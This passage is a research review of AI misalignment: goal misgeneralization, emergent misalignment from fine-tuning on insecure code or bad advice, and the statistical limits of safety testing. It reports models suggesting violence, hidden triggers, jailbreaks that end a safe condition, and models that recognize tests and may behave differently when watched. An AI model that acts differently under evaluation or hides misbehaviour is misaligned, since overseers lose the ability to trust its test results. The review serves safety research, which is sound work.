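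In the discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, participants nearly agreed on how much counting can contribute. A commenter argued that friendly goals will be rare under almost any way of measuring the space of goals, unless someone builds very specific information into the measure. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and pointed out that only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has readily produced clever animals with legs.

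The commenter's illustrative odds were too small to write out in full for a random network, about 20% for a network trained on human text, and perhaps 50% after further training. The commenter agreed that nearly all the work is in finding out how training changes the odds. The author agreed that counting gives some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the count is from how developers actually train these systems.

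## Fine-tuning experiments in which the preferred solution is the misaligned one

Experiments can show which solution training favours without counting goals. The experimenter chooses training data that fit both an intended behaviour and an unintended one, then changes the situation so that the two behaviours differ.

### A coin, a maze and a random seed

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, the video game behind the coin example in the dispute over counting arguments. The agent has to get past obstacles and enemies, and only the coin earns a reward. When they moved the coin after training from the right-hand end of the level to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end as competently as before. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the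 new situation but uses them for something other than the training reward.

Even an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. This small difference may only be because the standard agent is better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and moving it more often helped further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough. But agents that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept heading for the corner until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

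Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in another maze, where position gave no clue to the goal, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training data favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and its training algorithm.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same gap in systems much closer to practical use. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They repeatedly trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. In every application, models with the same held-out performance performed differently on stress tests,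 which measure behaviour that the held-out test doesn't cover.

In an underspecified problem, a model without the shortcut would score just as well as one with it, but nothing in training favours the model without it. In other cases, a model needs the shortcut to get the best possible score. For example, doctors sometimes draw on the skin around lesions they think are cancerous, and a classifier has to use the ink to do as well as possible on such photographs. Underspecified problems also differ in how strongly training favours one solution. The outcome depended on the seed in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, whereas different seeds gave the same unwanted behaviour in CoinRun, so the bias towards that behaviour was strong.

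### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming. These included suggestions of violence as a quick way to make money and arguments for wiping out humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

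To measure misalignment, Betley's team had another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions the team had chosen because they produced interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions the team had registered in advance.

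Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the user asked for it for a computer security class. The effect therefore depends on the context as well as the flawed code, perhaps because the context changes what kind of assistant would write such an answer.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the sets of incorrect answers made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the matching correct answers did not. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training was affected about as much, so the misalignment doesn't come only from losing safety training.

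Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers. This also produced general misalignment, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer. They take this to mean that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

### The narrow solution exists but costs more

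In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Anna Soligo and colleagues asked why fine-tuning on bad medical advice makes a model broadly misaligned, when a model that learned only to give bad medical advice would also fit the training data. Experts who took part in a pre-registered survey failed to predict this effect.

Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn the narrow behaviour if training also penalizes changes in its behaviour elsewhere. We can write the combined loss as

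$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta,\theta_0),$$

where $L$ is the loss on the narrow data, $\theta_0$ are the weights before fine-tuning, and the KL divergence measures how far the model's answers to other kinds of prompts have moved. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar penalty as a defence but computes it on the narrow training data, where it also resists the behaviour that the developers want to teach.

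The network is therefore able to represent the narrow solution, and ordinary training passes it over. To find out why, Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions in two ways. Let $\Delta$ be the change that fine-tuning makes to the model. Efficiency is the loss a solution achieves with a change of a given length $c$, and stability is how little the loss rises when noise disturbs the change:

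$$\text{efficiency: }\ L\Big(\theta_0+c\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}\Big),\qquad
\text{stability: }\ L\big(\theta_0+\Delta+\varepsilon\|\Delta\|\,r\big)-L(\theta_0+\Delta).$$

Here $r$ is a random unit vector orthogonal to $\Delta$, and $\varepsilon$ sets the amount of noise. Lower is better on both measures, and the general solution scored lower on both.

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose fine-tuning can adjust two weights, $u$ and $v$. $u$ acts on a strong feature for careless or malicious speakers, which affects every prompt, and $v$ acts on a weak feature for bad medical advice, which affects only medical prompts. The model's score for giving a bad answer is $10u+2v$ on medical prompts and $10u$ on all others, and the loss on the medical data is $\ln(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. A score of 4 fits the data well, with a loss of 0.018. The general solution $(u,v)=(0.4,0)$ and the narrow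 solution $(u,v)=(0,2)$ both reach this score.

| | General solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the change | 0.4 | 2 |
| Loss when the change has length 0.4 | 0.018 | 0.37 |
| Loss after a harmful sideways push a tenth as long as the change | 0.020 | 0.13 |
| Score for bad answers on other prompts | 4 | 0 |

Gradient descent from zero changes $u$ five times as fast as $v$, because the gradient for each is proportional to the strength of its feature. By the time the medical score reaches 4, the score on other prompts is 3.85. Gradient descent favors small changes here, as theorists can prove it does in linear regression, but the pretrained features determine which change is small. A penalty on other prompts holds $u$ near zero, so the medical score has to come mostly from $v$. If the developers later drop the penalty and keep training, $u$ starts to grow again.

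Soligo and colleagues also measured how much each solution changes the model's predictions on the kind of text used in pretraining. The general solution changed them more. This would make sense if pretraining had strengthened the feature that the general solution uses. Stories and forum posts contain many people who are careless or cruel about everything, and very few who give bad advice only on medicine, so the general feature is much more useful for predicting this text than the narrow one.

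If this explanation is right, changing the pretraining text might make fine-tuning less likely to produce the general solution. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is the only recent experiment to have tried this, and it failed. Models pretrained on different mixtures of text about AI behaviour all became broadly misaligned after harmful fine-tuning, including those that had behaved better before it. But text about AI is only a small part of the text from which a model learns about bad characters.

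Like flatness and simplicity, efficiency and stability depend on how we parameterize the model. Multiplying the narrow feature by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 would make the narrow solution the shorter one without changing any answer. The measures aren't arbitrary, since gradient descent works on the weights as they are, but a result for one way of fine-tuning may not hold for another. The measures also compare solutions already found, and nobody has yet used them to predict a surprising generalization.

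### A model that fits its data in the wrong way

These models are not overfitting in the classical sense. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice also gives bad medical advice to new patients, so the gap between its training error and its error on new examples of the same kind can be small. It has learned a real pattern in the data, but a broader one than its developers intended.

Schreiber and Goldstein imagine a developer who wants a model to write convincing but wrong medical advice to test medical students. The developer would want the narrow solution, but training reaches the general one because it is closer to the pretrained weights. Low error on the medical examples does not show which solution the model has learned.

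The preference doesn't favour misalignment as such. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model with about 200 harmless examples, even when these had nothing to do with alignment. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, likewise found that good answers of almost any one kind brought misalignment close to zero, whatever kind of data had caused it. Broad changes in either direction seem to be cheap for a pretrained network, which is presumably also why fine-tuning on a few thousand examples is so useful. (These models misbehave openly when asked ordinary questions, so the experiments say little about schemers, which would hide it.)

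### Loss, stopping time and the form of the update

If broad misalignment is one of several solutions that fit the data, a different training schedule might lead to a better one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such a schedule in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on risky financial advice while varying how the learning rate rose and fell. None of the 29 schedules combined a similar or lower training loss with better behaviour elsewhere.

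With 24 test questions, some runs seemed to beat others by 16 or 17 points out of 100 at a lower loss. With 200 or more questions, the largest difference shrank to between about 1.5 and 4 points, so most of the original gap was probably noise. Across most of their combinations of model and data, lower training loss went with more misalignment. This fits Soligo and colleagues' account, because a schedule changes the path training takes without making the narrow solution more efficient. But the search covered only one model and one data set.

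Schreiber and Goldstein reach the more reassuring conclusion that the problem is overtraining. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and checked them at intervals. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned with both random seeds. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping just before it kept 93% of the coding skill on average. Such stopping isn't possible with GPT-4o, but a learning rate of 0.03 times the default removed 76.5% of its misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

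The conclusion that early stopping can prevent misalignment while preserving most of the skill is too general. When the training data was reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, and early stopping could not prevent this in any of them while keeping 90% of the skill. The paper attributes this to the overlap between medical advice and test questions about safety. That explanation is reasonable, but developers can't count on their data being as unrelated to safety as Python code is.

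The late onset with code also fits poorly with the toy model, in which the general change comes first. This may be partly because the team defines a safe stopping point as the last one with no statistically significant difference from a model trained on secure code, so a small shift could already be present. Under adversarial prompts, one of the two consistently affected models, stopped early, behaved much like the fully trained version, which suggests that something had changed before the ordinary test could detect it. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a method that suppresses certain internal features prevented misalignment during one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned with further training.

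The form of the update may matter more than the schedule. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction of limited rank. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that on Qwen2.5-32B and insecure code, LoRA caused broad misalignment but training all the weights did not. Full training moved the model slightly away from the misaligned character, as measured along the internal direction associated with it. If this holds for other models, part of the general solution's advantage comes from the restriction to small corrections, and we can infer less from LoRA results than people assume about the rest of a developer's training process.

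### Transfer between similar prompts

Some researchers doubt that the general solution is really general. Askin and colleagues crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing), and fine-tuned a model on harmful answers from each of the 12 combinations. Misalignment spread more readily to other subjects than to other tasks, so a model trained to be a bad medical tutor was more likely to become a bad finance tutor than to write harmful summaries of medical texts. They found the same pattern in an artificial language where they could control how similar the tasks and subjects were.

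Part of the difference comes from how easily a prompt can be answered harmfully. It is easy to give harmful advice about a risky investment, but hard to summarize a passage of mathematics harmfully without writing nonsense.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) conclude that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch on an evil character. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. A model that was only told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

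The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because they averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer where it was strongest, although it appeared in many layers. In the advice data, nearby prompts were also more open-ended, so Askin and colleagues' point about room may partly explain the correlation.

Their other experiments are harder to dismiss. When the content was the same, training on data written as code caused on average 52.5% less misalignment than training on data written as advice. They also tested an earlier claim by Soligo's team that models fine-tuned on different harmful data share one internal direction of misalignment. Directions from two kinds of bad advice were similar, but those from bad advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%,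 while removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised them to 15.28%.

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that was active in all their misaligned models, including those trained on code, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* supports an intermediate view, with evidence for a partly shared set of directions.

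These results don't refute Soligo and colleagues' comparison, because an efficient solution can affect prompts far from the training data even if its effect weakens with distance. In the toy model, the strong feature would act with strength 10 on prompts similar to the training data and perhaps 3 on distant ones. But the results do mean that a solution's generality is a matter of degree, and a penalty that keeps the model's behaviour fixed on some prompts may still let it change on others.

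### How to measure broad misalignment

The standard test for emergent misalignment can count off-topic answers as misaligned. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a post from January 2026, points out that a model trained on risky financial advice may bring finance into its answer to an open question such as "What is your wish?" The judge marks the answer as misaligned, though the model has only brought its training subject into an unrelated question. A small model fine-tuned on fantasy stories also scored badly because it answered serious questions with rambling fiction. When the judge received a description of the training data and instructions to ignore such cases, the measured rates of misalignment fell sharply.

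A researcher on the original experiment replied that the team had checked the judge by hand for GPT-4o, and that the problem matters more for comparing models than for showing that the effect exists. That seems right for insecure code, where some answers are unmistakably malicious. The reply is less reassuring about the many later studies that reuse the test on other data and report rates of a few percent.

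Harmless data can produce similar misalignment rates. *Position* (2026) fine-tuned models on unusual aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones, and the standard test classed 5.88% and 4.52% of the coherent answers as misaligned, respectively. Any claim about harmful data therefore needs a harmless-data baseline. Coherence thresholds also vary: *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) keeps answers scoring at least 30, while the original test requires more than 50.

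The most thorough attempt at a replacement is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, using 3,202 test items. They removed items that overlapped with the training subject and trained matching models on harmless answers to the same prompts, which showed almost no shift. For each behaviour, with rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ after, they report

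$$\frac{r'-r}{1-r},$$

the share of the remaining room for misbehaviour that fine-tuning used up.

The old eight-question rate tracked the total amount of change fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but poorly indicated which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave a rate of 0.00 on the old questions, averaged over the eight models, but increased discrimination by 0.18.

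The largest shifts were often in deception, but the formula exaggerates these because the models already gave deceptive answers 46% to 70% of the time before fine-tuning. A rise from 60% to 70% counts as 0.25, while a rise from zero to 10% counts as 0.10. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and its susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found a strong one. These results may not conflict, because the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested has 70 billion weights, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects from code, and the two studies used different tests and data.

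Misalignment rates also depend on the context of the questions. Some developers try to prevent emergent misalignment by adding an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to behave badly in general. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a version of GPT-4.1 trained this way on answers sampled from the model itself showed no misalignment under harmless instructions, but 11.6% of its answers were misaligned when given the exact instruction from training.

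## What held-out tests can certify about alignment

A test can only find failures under the conditions it covers. The version of GPT-4.1 that misbehaved when given its training instruction would pass any test that left the instruction out. But for the conditions a test does cover, its guarantee still holds when capacity theory fails.

### A fixed model and fresh data

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't cover training error, but it does apply if developers finish the model first and then draw $n$ fresh examples from the distribution $D$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the model's error $L_T(h)$ on this test set satisfies

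$$|L_D(h)-L_T(h)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The formula doesn't depend on the hypothesis class or on code length. With 10,000 test examples and $\delta$ at 5%, the test error and the population error differ by at most 1.4 percentage points, whether the model has a thousand weights or a trillion.

Safety tests often end without a single failure, and a sharper bound then applies. A model that fails with probability $p$ gets through $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives an upper limit of

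$$p=1-\delta^{1/n},$$

which at 95% confidence is roughly $3/n$. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the formula to systems trained by reinforcement learning, where about 45 clean runs are enough to certify a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.03% at 95% confidence. A failure rate at that limit would produce 300,000 failures in a billion uses. A single failure among the 10,000 tests would raise the limit to 0.047%, and lowering it to one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure. These figures depend on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure rates by expected queries. It does the calculation first for harmful answers alone, then with missing refusals included, and then with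 gibberish included as well.

A clean result is also weak evidence against very rare harm. A model that fails once in 100,000 uses has a 90% chance of passing 10,000 tests, so passing barely distinguishes it from a perfect model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any test budget there is a harm rate below which a clean result can't be informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. A stricter judge that also counts borderline answers can avoid this limit, because borderline answers are more common. But the developers then have evidence about borderline answers, and have to argue that it also applies to seriously harmful ones.

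### Estimating failures too rare to see

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that they usually refuse may occasionally get a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five safety-trained open models on 313 harmful requests. With only its most probable answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them, but with 10,000 random answers to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

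These probabilities contain information about failures that haven't happened yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures how likely each question in a small test set is to produce some behaviour, then extrapolates to the worst question in a much larger set. Let $p_n$ be the threshold such that only one question in $n$ has a higher probability of producing the behaviour. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that $-\ln p_n$ often falls as a power of $n$.

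Suppose $p_{100}$ is one in a million and $p_{1{,}000}$ is one in 10,000. Increasing the number of questions tenfold then multiplies $-\ln p_n$ by two thirds. If each further tenfold increase does the same, $p_{10{,}000}$ is 0.2%, $p_{100{,}000}$ is 1.7% and $p_{1{,}000{,}000}$ is 6.5%. A thousand questions that produced no harmful answers could thus be enough to predict that a larger set would include a question that regularly produces them. Jones and colleagues fit the curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

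They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. For the single most dangerous question, they report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. The average error there was a factor of about 50, but the large misses were mostly on probabilities so small that the absolute error stayed under two percentage points. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to compute than the probability of any harmful answer.

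Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for specialized assistants and asked a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. A forecast is most useful when no instructions in the small set made the misaligned choice the more likely one. In those cases, the forecast probabilities were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for a simpler statistical model.

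The largest sets in these experiments were about a thousand times the size of the small ones, and real use can exceed a test set by a much larger factor. The method also assumes that the worst questions lie on the same curve as the bad ones. A hidden trigger phrase would break that assumption, because a test set without the phrase would not reveal the problem.

Measuring a small probability by plain repetition is expensive. Angell and colleagues therefore sample from a deliberately unsafe version $q$ of the model $p$, which they make by adding a vector to its internal activations, and correct for the substitution:

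$$\hat P(\text{harm})=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge finds answer $x_i$ harmful and 0 otherwise. If 50 of 500 answers are harmful and the original model is a thousand times less likely to give each of them, the estimate is one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, but that check can't confirm estimates much below one in 10,000, and some published estimates are far smaller. The method needs access to the model's weights, and it works poorly for any harm that the unsafe version seldom produces. So far it covers only single answers from models that don't reason at length first.

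Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick anyone. The most harmful rewording of a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Estimates from 30% of the rewordings predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. But the split was random, so nearly every request had rewordings in both groups, which made this a weak test of prediction for unseen requests.

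Other methods break a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one prompt in ten reaches the first level of severity, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, then only one prompt in a million reaches the sixth level, but each step is common enough to sample. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses this approach, without access to model weights, to estimate the probability of answers that consume extreme amounts of computing resources. Its estimates for 12 models varied substantially with both the model and the assumed distribution of prompts. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) works within a single answer, giving more of the sampling budget to partial answers that look likely to end badly.

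Estimating a failure rate ten times too low is usually worse than estimating it ten times too high, because a low estimate may let a real failure through, while a high one wastes some auditing effort. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers scoring rules that can weigh these two errors differently. Developers who want a guarantee still have to rely on the zero-failure bound, because each shortcut for estimating rare failures adds assumptions about the model's rare behaviour.

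### Sampling the requirements too

Even a precise failure rate covers only the kind of failure that developers thought to score. In October 2026, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proposed a framework, Aligned-PAC learning, that treats the choice of what to score as a sampling problem too. Developers describe what they want through a large collection of requirements. Each requirement $t$ has its own loss, its own source of examples $D_t$ and a maximum acceptable average loss $\tau_t$. Developers train the model on some requirements and ask whether it also meets others.

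For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit how far the car departs from human driving on ordinary roads, and another might limit collisions in hazardous situations. If developers averaged both kinds of error into one loss, slightly better imitation on empty roads could outweigh much worse responses to rare hazards. With separate requirements, the car gets no extra credit for beating a threshold, and developers can give the hazard requirement as much weight as they like, however rarely hazards occur.

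Write $r_t(h)$ for the expected loss of model $h$ on requirement $t$. The risk under a distribution $Q$ of requirements is the average squared violation,

$$R(h;Q)=\mathbb E_{t\sim Q}\big[\max(r_t(h)-\tau_t,\,0)^2\big],$$

and the misalignment gap is the risk over the whole population of requirements minus the risk over the training requirements. A small gap is good news only if the training risk is small too.

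Theorem 1 gives the cost of measuring the gap for a finished model. If losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ takes

$$N=\left\lceil\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil\text{ fresh requirements},\qquad k=\left\lceil\frac1\varepsilon\right\rceil\text{ examples of each}.$$

The other half of the comparison uses the same number of draws from the training requirements, again with fresh examples. For $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 95% confidence, $N$ is 14,023 and $k$ is 20, so the two halves together use 560,920 examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, random error with this many requirements contributes at most $\varepsilon/4$ to each risk. Judging a requirement from only $k$ examples adds a bias of up to $1/(4k)$, which is another $\varepsilon/4$, so the errors in the two risks add up to at most $\varepsilon$. As in any held-out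 test, this bound does not depend on the capacity of the model's class.

An accuracy of 0.05 still allows large violations, because the violations are squared. If the training risk is zero, a gap of 0.05 could mean that the model exceeds every threshold by 22 percentage points, or that it fails 5% of the requirements completely. An accuracy of 0.01 would take about 350,000 fresh requirements with 100 examples each.

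Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give an estimator whose total number of examples grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^3$. It scores many requirements on one example each, then adds corrections from larger samples. For a correction at level $j$, it draws a requirement and $2^j$ examples, scores the requirement on all of them, and subtracts the average of its scores on the two halves. The one-example scores plus the corrections up to level $J$ have the same expected value as scoring every requirement on $2^J$ examples. The corrections shrink quickly as $j$ grows, so only a few requirements need large samples. In the worst case, no method can improve on this rate.

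With the constants in the proof, however, the improved estimator needs fewer examples than the simple one only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0015. For $\varepsilon=0.05$ at 95% confidence, it would need about 17 million examples, thirty times as many as the simple one.

For most purposes a third procedure looks more practical. Developers draw fresh requirements and accept the model only if it meets the threshold on every one. Passing 120 requirements with 35 examples each, or 4,200 examples in total, certifies at 95% confidence that the model exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of all requirements. However, a model that only just meets its thresholds will probably fail such a test by chance, and a margin of 0.1 is far too large for dangerous behaviour. For a margin of 0.001, the general formula requires about 347,000 examples per requirement, although around 700 are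 enough if the threshold is zero and the model is rejected after a single failure.

All these guarantees hold only relative to the distribution of requirements, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to build a distribution that captures what people want. Thousands of near-duplicate requirements would satisfy the mathematical conditions but leave out important matters. They suggest having an AI agent generate the requirements, but the agent might overlook the same things as the model under test.

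The paper also gives no general theorem about when training on some requirements leads to success on others. Such a theorem would need some measure of effective complexity, and the paper notes that existing measures are often too loose to explain even ordinary generalization. Its training method repeatedly gives more weight to the requirements that the latest model handles badly, and it is proved to work only for the training requirements. The proof assumes that a single model could meet practically every requirement with room to spare, and that each round of training finds a nearly optimal model for the current weights. With 1,000 requirements and a net slack of 0.1, this guarantee requires about 31,700 rounds.

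### When use differs from the test

Suppose 1% of real inputs are of a kind that the tests never included, and the other 99% match the tests. After 10,000 clean tests, the guaranteed limit on the failure rate is then about 1.03%, or about 10 million failures in a billion uses, instead of 0.03%. More tests of the same kind can't bring the limit below 1%. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test questions from past use or a small trial release, which helps as long as users keep asking for similar things. But requests change as attackers adapt to the model and ordinary users find new uses for it.

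The "saferous" model of Ebtekar and colleagues is the extreme case. It is safe while some condition holds and dangerous afterwards, so it passes every test that developers run while the condition holds. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that most jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training, can be seen as ending such a condition. For example, if every harmful request in training was phrased openly, an attacker might end the condition by hiding one inside a story.

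Developers can test a condition they have thought of by breaking it on purpose, for example by disguising requests, changing the date in the prompt or including the training instruction. If the condition fails in a tenth of the tests and the model then always misbehaves, a few dozen tests will almost certainly reveal the misbehavior. But the number of possible conditions is unlimited, and held-out tests don't show which ones to break.

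### Choosing a model by its results

The zero-failure bound applies to one model, chosen before the test. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 models on the same 10,000 tests, and each model has a true failure rate of 0.05%. About seven will pass all of them by luck, and the usual upper bound of 0.03% will be wrong for all seven.

If the developer chose the 1,000 candidates in advance, the union bound corrects for this. Dividing $\delta$ by 1,000 raises the limit only from 0.03% to 0.1%. This correction fails when developers read the prompts a model failed and train the next model on them. A model could then pass by memorizing 10,000 safe answers, which would guarantee nothing about new prompts. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore require another independent evaluation or an analysis that accounts for the selection.

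A similar problem arises even with a single model if testers decide when to stop as they go, because the ordinary formula assumes a fixed number of tests. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal a failure testers haven't seen before. With high probability, the limit holds at every point during testing at once, so testers can stop as soon as it falls below their target. This again assumes that inputs keep coming from the same distribution.

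### Models that recognize a test

Developers can't easily test how a model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it. Frontier models distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance, according to *EvalDetectBench* (2026). Even the four open models in that comparison would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one about 80% of the time.

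Recognizing a test matters for safety only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which strengthening or weakening a model's internal representation of being tested changed its behaviour, though the size and direction of the change differed between models. Adding or removing written remarks about being tested changed the rate of covert actions in one study, but had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models in another.

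Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests as tests, behaves perfectly in those, and acts in the rest as it would in real use. If recognition is unrelated to which inputs would make the model fail, 10,000 tests without a failure provide as much evidence as 1,000 unrecognized ones, and the upper limit on its failure rate in real use is 0.3%. If the model recognizes 99% of tests, the limit rises to 3%. Developers can't apply this correction reliably because they don't know what share of tests the model recognizes.

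They can make tests harder to recognize. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulated use with traditional handcrafted tests on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. On three measures of awareness, rates in simulated use were within 2.6 times those in real use, much closer than rates in the traditional tests.

Developers also search a model's written output for remarks such as "this is probably a test". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that such remarks were about as common in most of its safety tests as in real use; the jailbreak test was the exception. It adds that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so a lack of such remarks isn't evidence that the test was convincing.

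Using many kinds of test may not solve the problem. If a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, every result reflects that strategy. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows that the results together can then carry no more information about the model's safety than the strategy does.
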